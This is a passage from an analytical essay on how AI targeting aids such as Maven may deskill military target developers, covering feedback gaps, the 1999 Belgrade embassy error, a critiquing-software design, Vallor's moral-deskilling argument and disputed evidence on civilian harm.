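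An aid can also fail while appearing to work normally, for instance when conditions change. The Pentagon first trained Maven's detection models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, according to Shabibi. Software trained on one country's roads and vehicles may misread another's. Sites also change use. The Joint Chiefs of Staff point out that an element listed as critical in a reference handbook may no longer be critical if the site has stopped doing its main job. An aid that relies on the old entry would show a depot as working even if it had been abandoned or now housed families.

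Adversaries who learn what the software marks can cause errors on purpose, by setting out decoys that it will mark or moving weapons in vehicles that it does not. An analyst who has built many cases by hand might ask what a supposed base lacks, such as fuel deliveries, guards or rubbish. Someone who only reviews the software's evidence has less reason to think about what is missing.

Analysts need more skill to handle errors like these than to handle an outage, because they have to think of a rival explanation when the answer on the screen looks complete.

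Skilled people also miss such errors. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that July that officers had used a flawed method to locate the headquarters, that none of the databases used to validate targets had the embassy's correct address, and that no reviewer had caught either mistake. One intelligence officer doubted the location and told colleagues, but the strike went ahead. Keeping analysts skilled would therefore help only if they can consult independent evidence and someone acts on their doubts.

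### Which findings carry over

An endoscopist who removes a growth gets a pathologist's report on it within days, and does hundreds of examinations a year. Target developers get much less feedback. The last phase of the targeting cycle assesses whether an attack had the intended effect, but a crater does not show whether a warehouse held rockets, and the attack may have destroyed the evidence. Developers also rarely learn whether they were right to set a candidate aside, since nobody may ever check the site.

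The feedback that does arrive can be late and disputed. In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, Shabibi writes. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The public learned of Maven's role only in 2026, from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Maven correctly detected the vehicle, but the dispute is about who was in it, which detection software does not determine.

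| Finding | Does it carry over to target developers? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors whose software gave them less support listed more risks from memory | Better than any other | Both jobs require people to think of possibilities from partial records |
| Finnish accountants forgot that a step in their work existed | Yes, and the gap might last longer | The accountants' clients had their own figures and complained |
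| Pilots who seldom landed flew less precisely | Weakly | Measuring coordinates is the closest equivalent |
| Endoscopists found fewer adenomas without AI | At most to people who search images | The cause is disputed, and the task is mainly visual |
| Pilots who landed often stayed precise | Doubtful | Their instruments showed each error within seconds |

The last row matters most for anyone planning AI-off practice. Target developers who worked on real cases without the aid would get as little feedback as Volz's students did, so they might stay fluent at writing files without becoming more accurate. Old cases with known outcomes would be better practice, but they exist only where troops captured the site or someone opened the archives. They are also not a representative sample, because armies capture some kinds of site more often than others.

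The lack of feedback also means that a command cannot detect a decline in skill from its daily results. It would have to test people, for instance with a yearly version of Dowling's memory test for auditors. Developers could get a folder with the conclusion removed and, without the software, list what the site might be, what they would need to know and why it might matter. Experts who knew the outcome of the case would mark the answers.

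### Software that looks for holes in the case

A critiquing aid would suit this job because the doctrine already requires the analyst to write down a reasoned case. Suppose an analyst concludes that the warehouse stores rocket parts and writes the statements of function, significance and expectation. The software then searches the same reporting for problems. It might point out that the latest photograph is eleven weeks old, that three of the four reports trace back to one informant, or that a food charity rented the building last spring. The analyst has to decide what these findings mean, look for more evidence, and repair or drop the case.

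With this design, the analyst keeps practising most of the steps marked "producing" in the table, including stating what is unknown. The comments are about the analyst's own reasoning, and comments of this kind seemed to help people learn in some of the short experiments described earlier. The analyst also gets some feedback within minutes, in a job where the outcome may never become clear. But this feedback is about the quality of the argument, so an analyst can learn to write cases that satisfy the critic and still be wrong about the building.

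A recommending system earlier in the process would undo part of the benefit. If Maven has marked the warehouse and ranked it above forty others, the analyst writes the case for a target the system selected and gets no practice at deciding what to look at. To preserve that skill, a command would have to let analysts nominate some targets from raw reporting before they see the ranking, then compare the two lists.

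The critic also can't supply evidence that nobody has. If it had searched the CIA's databases in 1999, it would have found the same wrong address for the embassy. The critic would be too slow for an attack that a commander calls in within minutes, as at Barisha, unless analysts had prepared for such targets beforehand. It could also be wrong and lead an analyst to drop a sound case, which could do harm too, since the site might be launching rockets at a town.

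If the software always presented the strongest case that the site is civilian, analysts would at least not mistake a lack of objections for approval. But they would still have to read the argument and take it seriously.

### Moral skill and civilian harm

Target developers also practise a kind of moral attention when they ask who else uses a building or what a town would do without its water pump. The philosopher Shannon Vallor applied the idea of deskilling to such abilities in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013) and developed it in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). In Vallor's account, which draws on Aristotle, people acquire moral skill by repeatedly acting in situations that call for it. They learn to notice what matters morally and to respond well, and this practice supports virtues such as practical wisdom. If machines handle those situations instead,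 people get less practice, and the virtues may not develop. Vallor feared that soldiers who handed over decisions about force could lose the restraint and judgement that their profession's ethical standing depends on.

Vallor wrote mainly about weapons that act on their own. A person who works with Maven still decides, so her argument applies only if approving a machine's recommendation gives less moral practice than making the choice oneself. This seems likely where the person spends seconds on each case, but is less clear where an analyst has to write down who would be harmed. Vallor also thought technology could strengthen moral skill if people designed and used it for that purpose.

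Vallor argued philosophically and did not measure anyone's moral skill. Repeated practice can also harden people. Soldiers who choose targets every day might become careful or indifferent, and if they become indifferent, losing the practice would matter less than Vallor supposed. A simple test would be to give developers target folders that contain signs of civilian use, such as traffic that peaks at school hours, and count how many mention those signs unprompted.

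In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Armed Conflict* (2019), the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for the law of war, acknowledged that faster and broader analysis by AI could help commanders comply with the law and reduce the danger to civilians. It also warned that relying too much on such analysis could lead to worse decisions and violations of the law, and it called for people to keep control and judgement in decisions with serious consequences for human life. This requires people who can judge the analysis for themselves, a skill that using the software may weaken.

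Supporters of the software reply that commanders should judge it by its total effect. If an aid finds more military targets than unaided analysts would and mistakes fewer bakeries for them, it saves lives even if the analysts become less skilled, much as surgeons no longer need to master every old operation. Vallor's argument does not refute this serious objection. People without software have bombed hospitals and weddings, and analysts' skill is worth protecting mainly because it protects the people whom errors would kill.

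But the claim that AI targeting has reduced harm lacks public evidence. In The Intercept's version of the investigation, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The analysis of Somalia found more civilian harm after Maven arrived there in December 2017.

That does not show that Maven caused the increase. The American government had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year, and either change could have raised the number of deaths. The number of strikes that used Maven remains classified, so outsiders cannot compare those strikes with the others.

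An aid that performs well overall might reduce mistakes in ordinary cases but make rare failures worse, because one flawed model can put the same error into hundreds of files before anyone notices. Analysts working without the aid make different mistakes from one another, and colleagues have some chance of catching them.
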